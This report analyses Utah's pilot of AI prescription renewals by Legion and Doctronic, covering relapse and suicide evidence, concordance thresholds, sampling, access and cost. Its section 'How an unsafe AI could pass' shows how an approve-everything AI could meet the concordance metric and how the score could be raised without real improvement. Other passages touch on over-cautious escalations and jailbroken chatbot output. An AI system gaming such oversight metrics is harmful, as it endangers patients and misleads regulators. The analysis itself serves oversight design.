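Recently discharged patients have a very high suicide rate, but they are few, so they account for a minority of suicides. *Contact With Mental Health Services Prior to Suicide*, a meta-analysis of studies mainly from Western Europe and North America, found that about 18% of people who died by suicide had been psychiatric inpatients in the previous year. The other 82% would have met Legion's hospital condition. In the studies that separated the sexes, 35% of the women and 20% of the men had been inpatients, so the rule is less likely to exclude at-risk men than at-risk women.

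The 18% figure may understate the rule's effect among psychiatric patients. It covers everyone who died by suicide, and about three quarters of them had no contact with mental health services that year. Among people under psychiatric care, a larger share of those who die by suicide have probably been in hospital. For patients who get an antidepressant from a family doctor, the share may be closer to 18%, because the review counted only psychiatric treatment as contact.

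Swedish figures are much higher. Of the 1,179 people in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015, 70% had received psychiatric inpatient care in the previous two years, according to Berge and colleagues. They also cite an earlier Swedish study that found a share of nearly half. Both figures cover two years, twice the period in Legion's rule, and the gap between them is hard to explain. In the 2015 data, only 12% had left a psychiatric hospital in their last three months, so even in Sweden the most dangerous period after discharge accounts for a small part of suicides.

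Berge and colleagues' findings also support a fixed rule. In the records of the 140 people who died within three months of discharge, doctors had noted suicidal thoughts in only 23 at the last recorded hospital consultation, though some records were incomplete. Neither those notes nor the doctor's overall judgment of risk predicted how soon the person died. The study included only people who died, so it does not measure how well doctors distinguish them from patients who survive. Still, it suggests that a recently discharged patient who seems well may not be safe. A rule based on the discharge date excludes that patient anyway, provided Legion learns of the hospital stay.

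### Relapse on an unchanged dose

An unchanged dose usually means nobody has recently seen a reason to alter the treatment. Requiring one also excludes patients in the uncertain weeks after a change. But an unchanged dose is much less useful for predicting whether a patient will stay well.

*Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021) reports the ANTLER trial, which followed people much like Legion's intended patients. The trial enrolled 478 adults from 150 general practices in England. Each had taken a standard dose of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine or mirtazapine for at least nine months, and all four drugs are on Legion's list. Participants had recovered from their latest episode of depression and felt well enough to consider stopping their medication.

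The researchers randomly assigned half of them to continue and half to taper off. Most people tapering off took half their dose for a month, then half doses and placebo on alternate days for another month, then placebo alone. Those on fluoxetine tapered faster because it leaves the body slowly. Everyone's capsules looked the same, so that neither patients nor their doctors would know who was still taking the drug.

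Of the 238 people assigned to continue, 92 (39%) relapsed over the year, compared with 135 of the 240 assigned to stop (56%). At any given point in the trial, the stopping group was relapsing at about twice the rate of the continuing group. A relapse meant at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest and another symptom, such as fatigue or poor sleep.

The 39% relapse rate in the continuing group matters more for Legion's rule. The researchers had expected only about 20% when they planned the trial. Some of the excess may have occurred because 30% of the group stopped taking the trial medication early. Some relapses were probably mild or short, since the group's average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire stayed at about 4 out of 27 all year. Even so, someone who has been well on the same dose for nine months has a substantial chance of becoming depressed again.

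A longer stability period would not remove the risk of relapse. The state's summaries and the news reports do not define a "recent" change, but ANTLER required nine months on one dose, which may well be stricter than Legion's rule, and some people who continued their medication still relapsed. Noticing a relapse when it begins would protect patients better. Among the people in the continuing group who relapsed and could say when, half had done so by week 19 and three quarters by week 28. A clinician who saw patients only every six months would therefore see many of those who relapsed well after they had become ill.

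The AI's questions could help catch relapses between visits. It would ask about symptoms roughly six times between visits with 30-day supplies, but only about twice with 90-day supplies. A longer supply is more convenient, but a relapse could go unnoticed for longer. Frequent questions would also produce many escalations. In ANTLER, 21% of the people who stayed on their antidepressant said at 12 weeks that they felt worse than when the researchers last saw them. If Legion sends every patient who gives that answer to a clinician, it could have to escalate about one request in five for that reason alone. A less sensitive test would mean fewer reviews but would miss more early relapses.

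Few relapses led to a hospital stay. Lewis and colleagues recorded 92 relapses in the continuing group, but only eight serious events that needed a hospital stay, for any cause. Someone who was badly depressed last winter may therefore not have been admitted to hospital, and if their dose also stayed the same, they would pass both stability rules.

The trial recorded no suicides or suicide attempts, which is reassuring but weak evidence because suicide is rare. Even if participants had the average suicide risk of discharged psychiatric patients, a trial this size would have had about a one in ten chance of recording no suicides.

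ANTLER is also an imperfect match for the pilot. More than nine in ten participants had a history of at least three episodes of depression, so a person who has had only one might do better. Only 6% of the people invited responded, and all who joined were considering stopping their antidepressants, while many of Legion's patients will not be. The trial did not test escitalopram, paroxetine, venlafaxine, bupropion or the anxiety drugs on Legion's list.

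A patient's history could improve the prediction. NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022), a one-page summary from the body that issues treatment guidance for England's health service, lists warning signs that include repeated episodes, severe depression in the past, incomplete recovery, other illnesses and difficult personal circumstances. None of these is among Legion's reported stability conditions. A woman recovering from her first episode and a woman who has had six can both have an unchanged dose and no recent hospital stay, though the second is more likely to relapse. Legion could still accept both, but check on the second more often or give her shorter supplies.

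### Continuing, reducing or stopping

ANTLER shows that continuing antidepressants prevents some relapses, but not whether a better way of stopping could work as well. A review published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in December 2025 compared the main options using 76 randomised trials with more than 17,000 adults, according to Burge's *Study compares antidepressant deprescribing strategies* (2025). Deprescribing means reducing or stopping a drug under supervision.

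The table compares each option with stopping abruptly. A relative risk of 0.5 means half as many relapses. The last column applies the terms of Legion's agreement.

| Option | Relative risk of relapse | Certainty of evidence | Can Legion's AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the usual dose with psychological support | 0.40 | Moderate | It can renew the drug |
| Continue the usual dose | 0.51 | Moderate | Yes |
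| Taper over more than four weeks with psychological support | 0.52 | Moderate | No |
| Continue on a reduced dose | 0.62 | Low | No |
| Taper over more than four weeks without added support | 0.81, no clear difference | Low | No |

Tapering slowly with support did about as well as continuing the antidepressant. Without support, tapering slowly was not clearly better than stopping abruptly, which fits the high relapse rate in ANTLER's stopping group. So for a patient who wants to come off an antidepressant, support during the taper may matter as much as its speed.

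The case for psychological support is uncertain. Christiaan Vinkers, an Amsterdam psychiatrist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, called the review the most comprehensive so far but described the certainty of its evidence as mixed. Pulse Today reported that the evidence on psychological support was of low quality. It also reported the researchers' caution that their findings do not suggest antidepressants are unnecessary.

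### Could easy renewals lead to over-treatment?

Brent Kious's worry about over-treatment applies to patients who pass every check. They are well and have no side effects worth reporting, but they may no longer need the drug. John Torous told Hart that deciding whether to stay on, reduce or stop a drug takes "more active management, changes, and careful consideration" than a refill check provides.

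ANTLER gives some idea of how many people this could affect. Of 100 patients like those in the trial, about 61 would stay well for a year if they continued their antidepressant and about 44 if they tapered off. If stopping does not itself protect anyone from relapse, those 44 would stay well either way, another 17 would stay well only if they continued, and 39 would relapse either way. *Neuropsychological markers of antidepressant action*, a later analysis of the trial data, also notes that over 40% of those who stopped did not relapse within 12 months.

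The trial therefore supports both sides. Many people could have stopped without relapsing that year, so Kious and Torous have reason to want the question of stopping raised. But a service that pushed everyone to stop would make some of them ill, and the main results do not show how to identify those people beforehand. Long treatment alone does not prove over-treatment. Burge notes that most guidelines recommend 6 to 12 months of antidepressants for an episode, while people take them for four years on average. Some of those people have had repeated episodes and have good reason to continue.

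Legion's system could bias decisions towards continuing medication. Its AI can either renew a prescription or escalate the request, and most of the medical reasons for escalation involve danger or deterioration. It would have no reason to escalate a request from a man who has felt well for three years on 50 mg of sertraline. His long recovery is a good reason to discuss stopping, but it also makes an automatic renewal more likely.

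The stability rule is a small inconvenience for patients who want to reduce their medication. If a clinician lowers a patient's dose to 25 mg, that counts as a recent dose change, and the patient loses access to AI renewals. A series of reductions over several months could exclude the patient for the whole taper and for some time afterwards. This exclusion is sensible because relapse is more likely during and after a taper, and a clinician should be following the patient, but it makes the service easiest to use for patients whose medication stays the same.

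Legion could also have a financial reason to keep patients on medication. Hart reported in April that the company planned to charge patients $19 a month, so a patient who stops treatment would also stop paying. The state's safeguards against financial incentives concern whether companies refer enough cases to clinicians, not how long patients stay on a drug. The monthly reports that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes also do not list how many patients reduce or stop their medication.

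Legion could reasonably reply that ordinary refills also prolong treatment, although Arthur MacWaters's published comments address safety screening and access to care, not over-treatment. Kious himself told Hart that most psychiatrists would probably renew an established patient's prescription without an appointment unless something worried them. If the alternative is a clinician who approves the request in a few seconds, the AI may prolong treatment no more than the clinician would, and it at least asks how the patient is. The objection is stronger for patients whose clinicians review the treatment when a refill is requested, because those patients would lose that review.

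### What the six-month visit can add

The agreement's main protection against indefinite renewal is the required visit to a provider. Its timing matches England's NICE guideline, *Depression in adults*, which recommends a review at least every six months for people who stay on an antidepressant to prevent relapse. At each review, the clinician should measure mood with a validated scale, check side effects, consider anything that affects the risk of relapse and discuss whether the patient wants to continue.

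Utah's rule, as reported, sets how often a patient must see a clinician but not what the visit must cover. A clinician who follows the English list would largely answer Kious's objection, but one who asks only whether everything is all right would also meet the deadline, and the treatment would stay as it was. The AI already asks about symptoms and side effects, so the visit adds most when the clinician covers the other two items on the list, the risk of relapse and the patient's wishes. Legion could help by sending the clinician a summary of the patient's answers and the length of treatment, but published accounts do not mention such a summary.

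Some patients may need a more direct prompt. For *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, Moura Ferreira, McDonald and colleagues (2026) interviewed patients in RELEASE, an Australian trial that encourages people who have taken antidepressants for more than a year to consider stopping, and supports those who do. This is nearly the opposite of a renewal service's approach. The trial's toolkit includes plans for hyperbolic tapering, in which reductions become smaller as the dose falls, to limit withdrawal symptoms. The trial is still testing whether the approach works.

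Legion's AI could provide a modest version of that prompt without changing anyone's dose. After a patient has been well for a year, it could ask whether they would like to discuss reducing or stopping their medication, and tell a clinician if they say yes. It could renew the current supply whatever they answer, so that they do not run out.

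## How will Utah know whether the limits are kept?

Utah will rely mainly on clinicians to check the AI's decisions. They will review every request at first and only a sample later. Legion must also send the state monthly reports. These checks should show if the AI often disagrees with clinicians, but they are much less likely to identify a patient who hid a hospital stay or to detect a serious harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

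### The three stages of review

The state judges the AI by its concordance with human reviewers, the share of reviewed requests on which both reach the same decision. The thresholds in the table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the sampling rate comes from Hart.

| Requests | When a clinician reviews them | Concordance needed | Most disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
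| First 250 | Before anything reaches the pharmacy | More than 98% | 4 |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards | More than 99% | 9 |
| All later requests | Afterwards, for a monthly random sample of about 5 to 10% | None reported | None reported |

Five disagreements in 250 would put concordance at exactly 98%, which is not enough. A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division must approve them.

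During the first 250 requests, a clinician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the tablets. For the next 1,000, the patient may already have them when a clinician reviews the case. No published account gives a deadline for that later review. A clinician who spots a mistake after two days can phone the patient, but after two months the patient may have finished the supply.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is inconsistent about who reviews the first 250 requests. The reviewer is a "licensed physician" in its fact sheet but a "licensed clinician", which could include a nurse practitioner, on its page for the pilot. TechRepublic, working from the agreement, also uses "clinician", so that is probably the actual term. The difference may not matter much, because a psychiatric nurse practitioner may know these drugs better than a physician from another field.

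Whether the reviewers work for Legion matters more, but no account makes this clear. Doctronic's reviewers are the company's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewers on Legion's payroll would know that a fifth disagreement could delay their employer's pilot.

The first 250 requests are also a total for all 15 drugs on the formulary. If patients requested each drug equally often, reviewers would see about 17 requests per drug, but they will probably see many for sertraline and few for desvenlafaxine. The Office has since changed Doctronic's contract so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals, but it has not announced the same change for Legion.

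### If Legion misses a threshold

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". If Legion had five disagreements in its first 250 requests, clinicians would presumably keep approving every renewal before it went out.

The Office does not explain how a company can try again. Legion might need a new batch of 250 requests, or it might keep adding requests until its overall agreement rate passed 98%. In the second case, if the first 250 requests had six disagreements, Legion would need another 51 requests with none.

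Luck also affects the result. An AI that agrees with reviewers 97% of the time in the long run would still pass the 98% test about one time in eight. If Legion could retry with a new batch, that AI would pass at least once in two attempts about one time in four. An AI that agrees 99% of the time would fail about one time in nine.

Doctronic's contract also lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem if the company fails to meet its obligations. If the company has no adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can enforce its usual rules again. Legion's contract may well contain the same clause, but the published accounts do not mention it.

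### How an unsafe AI could pass

Concordance weights every disagreement equally, whether the AI was too lax or too careful. The table compares two imaginary AIs in a scenario where clinicians would refuse 4 of the first 250 requests. It assumes that an unnecessary escalation counts as a disagreement.

| | AI that approves everything | AI that catches every unsuitable request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable requests approved | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
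| Suitable requests escalated | 0 | 5 |
| Disagreements | 4 | 5 |
| Concordance | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

An AI that approves every request will pass if reviewers would refuse fewer than 2% of them. That could happen in a pilot that accepts only stable patients who already take the drug.

Utah needs to count wrongly approved requests separately. The most useful figure is the share of unsuitable requests that the AI approved. Doctronic must report its agreement rates for acceptances and denials separately. This helps only a little, because an AI that approved every request would still score 98.4% on acceptances.

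Four unsuitable requests are also too few to measure this share well. An AI that caught all four might still miss about half of such requests in the long run. The Office could learn more by submitting test requests from invented patients, some of whom report a recent hospital stay or signs of mania, and counting how many of those the AI approves.

### Is 98% realistic?

Doctronic's early results suggest that Legion may find its threshold very hard to reach. In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually considered the renewal appropriate. Fierce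 Healthcare reports that at least one of the two reviewers approved 97% of the renewals, which would still be below Legion's threshold.

Reviewers agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overly cautious. At these rates, reviewers would dispute about 16 renewals and 22 escalations in 250 requests. Legion is allowed at most four disagreements in total.

Legion has fewer drugs and stricter conditions for patients, so its reviewers may find less to dispute. But clinicians disagree with each other too. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If two psychiatrists agreed on only 95% of Legion's requests, an AI that perfectly copied one of them would fail when the other reviewed it.

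Because the threshold is so strict, Legion could have an incentive to raise its score without improving the AI. It could ask to count a request as agreement if either of two reviewers approved it. If unnecessary escalations lower the score, Legion could also escalate fewer requests, though Utah's agreements are meant to discourage that. The Office may leave escalations out of Legion's score, since it wrote of Doctronic's system that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". No published account gives the formula for the score.

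The seriousness of each disagreement matters as much as the number of disagreements. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), each of Doctronic's disagreements is scored for risk using an established academic method. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, none of the reported cases had scored above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though Doctronic supplied those analyses itself. Similar scoring would help with Legion, because one renewal for a patient with mania is more worrying than four disputes over whether to ask another question.

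### Rare harms and small samples

If Legion completes its first 1,250 requests without serious harm to any patient, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 400. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If an event has not happened in any of *n* independent cases, its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. For 1,250 requests, *p* is then about 3/1,250, which is 0.24%, or about 1 in 417.

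Even this is optimistic, because some of the 1,250 requests will not end in an AI renewal. If Legion's AI escalated 28% of them, as Doctronic's did, 900 would remain and the upper limit would rise to 1 in 300. Clinicians might also have stopped some harmful renewals among the first 250, which they will not do once the AI works alone. The actual rate may be far lower than the upper limit. But at 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1 in 400 would mean 250 serious harms, and the trial would be too small to rule that out.

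Random sampling has a similar weakness. If reviewers check 5% of cases, a bad renewal has a 95% chance of being missed. If there are two in a month, reviewers have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). The table extends this to an AI that makes two bad renewals every month.

| Period | Bad renewals | Chance of seeing at least one, 5% sampled | Chance of seeing at least one, 10% sampled |
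|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Six months | 12 | 46% | 72% |
| One year | 24 | 71% | 92% |

Sampling will probably reveal a recurring fault, but often too late to protect the first patients it affects. According to TechRepublic, the agreement also provides for audits after incidents, but these depend on someone noticing a problem. Legion could improve its chances of catching faults by reviewing extra cases where the risk is higher, such as patients whose answers have changed since their last request.

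Utah could check some limits without sampling by requiring Legion to report every renewal outside the formulary or at a changed dose. A single lithium renewal should prompt an investigation even if concordance were 99.9%.

### What the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer who sees only the AI's record of the conversation may miss whatever the AI missed. Suppose a patient does not mention leaving a psychiatric hospital four months ago. The AI approves the renewal, and the reviewer, reading the same answers, approves it too. The case counts as agreement, even though the renewal breaks one of the pilot's main rules. Doctronic's results have the same limitation, because its reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate.

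The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on Doctronic's access to medical records that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because the people who choose such a service may differ from other patients.

A better test would have clinicians phone a random sample of patients, obtain their medical records and decide on each renewal without knowing the AI's decision. If 3 patients in 100 had had a disqualifying hospital stay, Utah would learn that those patients were ineligible, which even perfect concordance could not show. The published accounts do not mention any such test for Legion.

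### Monthly reports

Each month, Legion must report to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy the number of renewals accepted and denied, the concordance rates, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes. The office says it verifies the key figures. State law also requires it to audit participants regularly, but does not specify how often or by what method.

The count of adverse outcomes is likely to be incomplete. Doctronic has to report only those it "becomes aware" of, and Legion will face the same practical problem. If a patient is hospitalized after a renewal and never uses the service again, Legion may not find out. It could contact patients who do not return, since they may include some of those harmed most.

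Legion's early reports may also cover less than the contract suggests. By mutual agreement, Doctronic's early reports focused on core safety measures and left economic and public health outcomes for later.

As of early December 2026, Legion had no results to publish. The Office publishes the agreements, so anyone can check what a company must report, but no account mentions a duty to publish Legion's reports. In May 2026, the Office published a summary of Doctronic's first five months, and it could do the same for Legion. People can also request unpublished records under Utah's public records law, although Doctronic's contract protects its application from routine disclosure.

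The Office must also give a legislative committee a public report of its findings before 30 November each year. The 2026 deadline passed before Legion launched. The next report is due in November 2027, about eight months after Legion's first term probably ends, so Utah could extend the pilot before the legislature receives an annual report with any Legion results.

### Independent evaluation

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, examined the Doctronic pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, March 2026). She thought the pilot addressed a real problem, because patients struggle to get appointments and clinicians often handle renewal requests without pay, and that it deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". According to Stanford Law School's summary of the article, the pilot has meaningful safeguards,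 including physician review of early cases, but also several gaps. TechTarget reports that she is also concerned about "scope creep", in which a company changes its AI after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

| Mello's concern about Doctronic | Do Legion's terms meet it? |
|---|---|
| Little evidence of performance before launch | Not publicly. Legion has released no test results, though clinicians will check the first 250 requests before they take effect |
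| No plan for independent evaluation | Not in the reported terms. The state must audit the pilot, but no account mentions an outside evaluator |
| No plan to publish findings | No. The reported terms require reports to the Office only |
| Unclear accountability for errors | Largely, if Legion's contract follows the Office's current rules on insurance and disclaimers |
| Patients may lose a chance for preventive care | Partly. They must see a provider at least every six months, but the visit need not cover other health problems |
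| The company may change the AI after approval | Partly. The agreement fixes the tasks and drugs, but no account mentions a new review when Legion updates its AI |

Utah has since acted on some of these concerns. It has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic and appointed Mello to its advisory group on AI in healthcare. On 5 October 2026, the state announced a partnership with outside evaluators for its clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Utah Department of Commerce presented the partnership as part of more comprehensive oversight.

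It is unclear whether these evaluators will examine Legion. The Office says the evaluators will vet new proposals "moving forward", and Utah signed Legion's agreement seven months before the announcement. But the Office could ask them to review Legion's results, ideally while clinicians are still reading every case, before random sampling begins.

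## Whom do the limits leave out, and where else can they get a refill?

Legion's AI cannot help people who do not already have a prescription, and they probably include many of the Utahns who lack mental health care. The pilot also excludes people who have a prescription but recently changed their treatment, stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year or take a drug that is not on its list. Most of these patients can ask their own clinician for a renewal. If they run out first, a Utah pharmacist may be able to give them an emergency refill. Some can also apply to Doctronic, whose AI covers far more drugs and has no published rule about past hospital stays.

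### The dispute over access

Utah justifies the pilot by pointing to a shortage of mental health care that it says affects up to 500,000 residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that faster and cheaper renewals will save clinicians' time and prevent avoidable deterioration. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that the company considers the service "critical to expand access to hundreds of thousands of people" in Utah's shortage areas.

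Brent Kious, a University of Utah psychiatrist, suspects that the pilot "will not increase access for those who are most in need of care". The patients it is meant for already have someone who prescribes for them. Kious also thinks most psychiatrists renew prescriptions without charging or asking the patient to come in, except when something about the patient concerns them or the drug is fairly risky. Hart points out that Legion's AI is not allowed to handle those cases. The service is therefore open mainly to patients whose clinicians have the least reason to insist on a visit.

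Kious is right about people who have no treatment. Someone with untreated depression in a rural county needs a diagnosis and a first prescription, and Legion's AI can provide neither. MacWaters's "hundreds of thousands" are residents of shortage areas, and presumably only a minority of them take one of the 15 drugs. The pilot's direct benefit depends on the smaller number who take a listed drug, meet the conditions and have trouble getting it renewed. The state's summary does not estimate that number.

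Kious was describing what psychiatrists do for established patients, which doesn't help much if your psychiatrist has retired or your family doctor has left the clinic. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a 2024 newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. In its May memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and adds that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A renewal within minutes would really help someone who has no current prescriber and only ten days of escitalopram left.

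Refills through Legion would be only a temporary solution for a person without a clinician. Legion's patients must see a provider at least every six months, so that person would still have to find one. A video visit counts, which makes this easier in a remote county.

### Fewer lapses and more time for clinicians

The case for faster refills depends on how often slow ones interrupt treatment. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. These figures are a poor guide to Legion's pilot because they cover all drugs, including those for heart disease and diabetes, and Pavelle's "friction" includes being unable to afford the medicine. People also stop antidepressants because of side effects or because they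 feel better, and a quicker renewal would not prevent that.

Doctronic's pilot was meant to produce better evidence, but about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust data on benefits. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions about medical history. Some pharmacists found the system convenient when a patient needed a new authorisation.

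Clinicians are unlikely to save much time at first. Legion's clinical reviewers must check each of its first 1,250 requests, so they largely take over the work from patients' own prescribers. After that, if Legion's AI escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, and reviewers sampled 5 to 10% of the rest, clinicians would still see about a third of all requests.

The other two thirds would free some time. If a clinician spends two minutes on a routine refill, 1,000 renewals without clinician review would save about 33 hours, enough for 66 half-hour appointments. But those hours would be spread across many practices, and a psychiatrist with three fewer refills to approve in a day would not necessarily see another patient.

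Legion has given the technology industry a different account of the economics. Its Y Combinator profile presents the Utah authorisation as a way to cut the cost of clinical labour, "shifting this industry's economics from humans to tokens" (the units of text that AI models process). Lower labour costs could also widen access if patients get some of the savings.

### What patients would pay

In April, Legion advertised refills at $19 a month. The company had not launched by early December, so the price may change before launch. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in early 2026, according to Dinsmore. The table compares a year's fees at those prices for a patient on one drug who keeps the Legion subscription all year. The patient would also pay the pharmacy for the tablets.

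| Supply per renewal | Renewals a year | Legion | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 12 | $228 | About $48 |
| 60 days | About 6 | $228 | About $24 |
| 90 days | About 4 | $228 | About $16 |

On 90-day supplies, a Legion patient would pay about $57 per renewal. The comparison would change if the subscription included clinician visits or covered several drugs, but Hart's report doesn't specify either. Doctronic's 2025 proposal priced its video visits at $39 each. Two a year would cost $78, so even with those visits, a patient on 90-day supplies would pay Doctronic less than half of Legion's annual fee.

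A psychiatrist who renews the prescription for free is cheaper than either company. John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist, told Hart that he would personally avoid Legion's service for now. He thought patients whose treatment plan is working should probably stay with the clinician who made it.

The online process will exclude some people whatever the price. Drug Topics (2026) noted that Doctronic's reliance on internet access and photographs of old labels could exclude patients who are not comfortable with technology. Legion's identity check could also exclude patients without a valid government ID. These patients may well also struggle to reach a clinic.

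Patients whom Legion's AI rejects might still be able to speak to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that patients "in any active pilot" can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. That could help someone with a recent dose change who needs a refill on a Sunday. However, the offer appears in a passage about AI systems that diagnose and treat, so it may not apply to Legion.

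### An emergency refill from a pharmacist

Patients who discover at the pharmacy that they have no refills left may be able to get an emergency refill without AI. According to the Office's May memorandum, Utah's existing rules let a pharmacist dispense one without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently using it, and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist may give either a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed.

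As the memorandum describes it, the rule does not depend on the patient's psychiatric history. A woman who left a psychiatric hospital four months ago and runs out of venlafaxine on a Saturday cannot use Legion, but her pharmacist may refill the prescription. The same goes for a man whose dose of sertraline went up last month. Because lithium and antipsychotics are not controlled substances, the rule could also cover them, although Legion's agreement excludes them.

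The pharmacist does not have to agree, and with some drugs would have good reason to hesitate. For example, a pharmacist who sees that a patient on clozapine has no recent blood count would probably want to speak to the clinician first. The patient also needs to go to a pharmacy that holds the prescription, so someone who has just moved across the state may have to call their old pharmacy first.

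According to the memorandum, pharmacists in most states may dispense an emergency refill when they have tried in good faith to reach the prescriber and failed. Thirty days is usually long enough to get an answer from an existing clinician, but may not be enough to get a first appointment with a new one.

The Office cites these refills as a precedent for AI renewals because both can go ahead without the patient's full medical record. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a chatbot, a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them.

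### Could a patient whom Legion rejects use Doctronic?

Patients left out by Legion's limits can often get a refill through Doctronic, though a physician may end up making the decision. Doctronic's signed formulary has 192 entries, two of which the state has since removed. It includes 11 of the 13 drugs in the published version of Legion's list, all except trazodone and mirtazapine. It also includes some drugs that Legion's AI may not renew, such as the older antidepressants nortriptyline and doxepin, and propranolol, a heart drug that some people take for anxiety. The formulary does not specify the form of each drug, so a patient on plain bupropion or venlafaxine tablets might also qualify.

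Under Doctronic's published protocol, the system checks for conflicts and complications. The protocol has no one-year rule on hospital stays and no fixed waiting period after a dose change. The system compares the patient's label with the prescription history in Surescripts, the national network, and sends the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. A man whose sertraline went from 50 mg to 100 mg six weeks ago would pass this check with a photo of his new bottle, but a photo of the old one would send his case to a clinician.

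The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works, what else they take and whether they have had any "new medical events". The system must escalate complex cases, so it would probably refer someone who mentions a recent stay in a psychiatric hospital to a physician. The Office also says that its clinical pilots have not included patients whose condition is not stable. As with Legion, a patient who doesn't mention the stay might pass the screening.

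The missing rule matters more for nortriptyline because an overdose can cause fatal heart rhythms and is much more dangerous than an overdose of an SSRI. A patient who left hospital two months ago after an overdose could ask Doctronic for a 90-day supply of nortriptyline, while Legion's rules would stop its AI from renewing the same patient's sertraline, an SSRI. The hospital's outpatient team or the patient's own clinician would be a far better source for either drug.

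For now, human review may reduce this danger. In the summer of 2026, physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so a patient's $4 in effect paid for a doctor to look at the request. The AI can act alone on a group of drugs only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office's approval. The formulary lists antidepressants under "Mental Health and Brain Health", together with drugs for migraine, dementia and Parkinson's disease. If the Office counts prescriptions by the same groups, refills of migraine tablets could help qualify the AI to renew antidepressants unsupervised.

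The table applies the published rules to people Legion's AI would or might turn away. Each person lives in Utah, has run out of the drug, and uses a pharmacy that has it on file.

| Patient | Emergency refill from a pharmacist | Renewal through Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline dose raised six weeks ago | Possible | Possible, if the label shows the new dose |
| Takes escitalopram; left a psychiatric hospital eight months ago | Possible | Can apply, but a physician may have to decide |
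| Takes nortriptyline, no recent changes | Possible | Possible |
| Takes lamotrigine for bipolar disorder | Possible | No, not on the formulary |
| Takes lithium or an antipsychotic | Possible, but the pharmacist may want to call the clinician | No, not on the formulary |
| Takes clonazepam or a stimulant | No, controlled substance | No, controlled substance |

Patients on controlled substances have the fewest options, since they need a clinician for every new authorisation. Those on benzodiazepines should call well before they run out, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

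Anyone considering Doctronic should first check that its pilot is still running. Its one-year term ended on 24 October 2026, and the Office had said that any continuation would need a new decision. Two weeks before that date, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots, along with those of Legion, Nolla and August AI. August AI also handles refills, so it is worth checking its formulary, which Utah publishes in the signed agreement.

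### The medical board's objection to Doctronic

Doctronic's wider reach has also brought it more opposition. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. By then, according to Fierce Healthcare, the system was already live. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported the board's argument that without contact with a physician, patients could "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Security researchers had also drawn unsafe output from Doctronic's public chatbot, although the Utah system has some safeguards independent of the chatbot.

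The next day, the state refused the board's demand for an immediate halt. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill, which was a fair answer to that demand. For the later phases, the officials cited clinician review soon after each renewal, then random sampling, and the requirement that patients see a physician at regular intervals. This partly addresses the board's worry about outdated treatment, though the reply does not give the length of the intervals. The officials also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting, but they invited its members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

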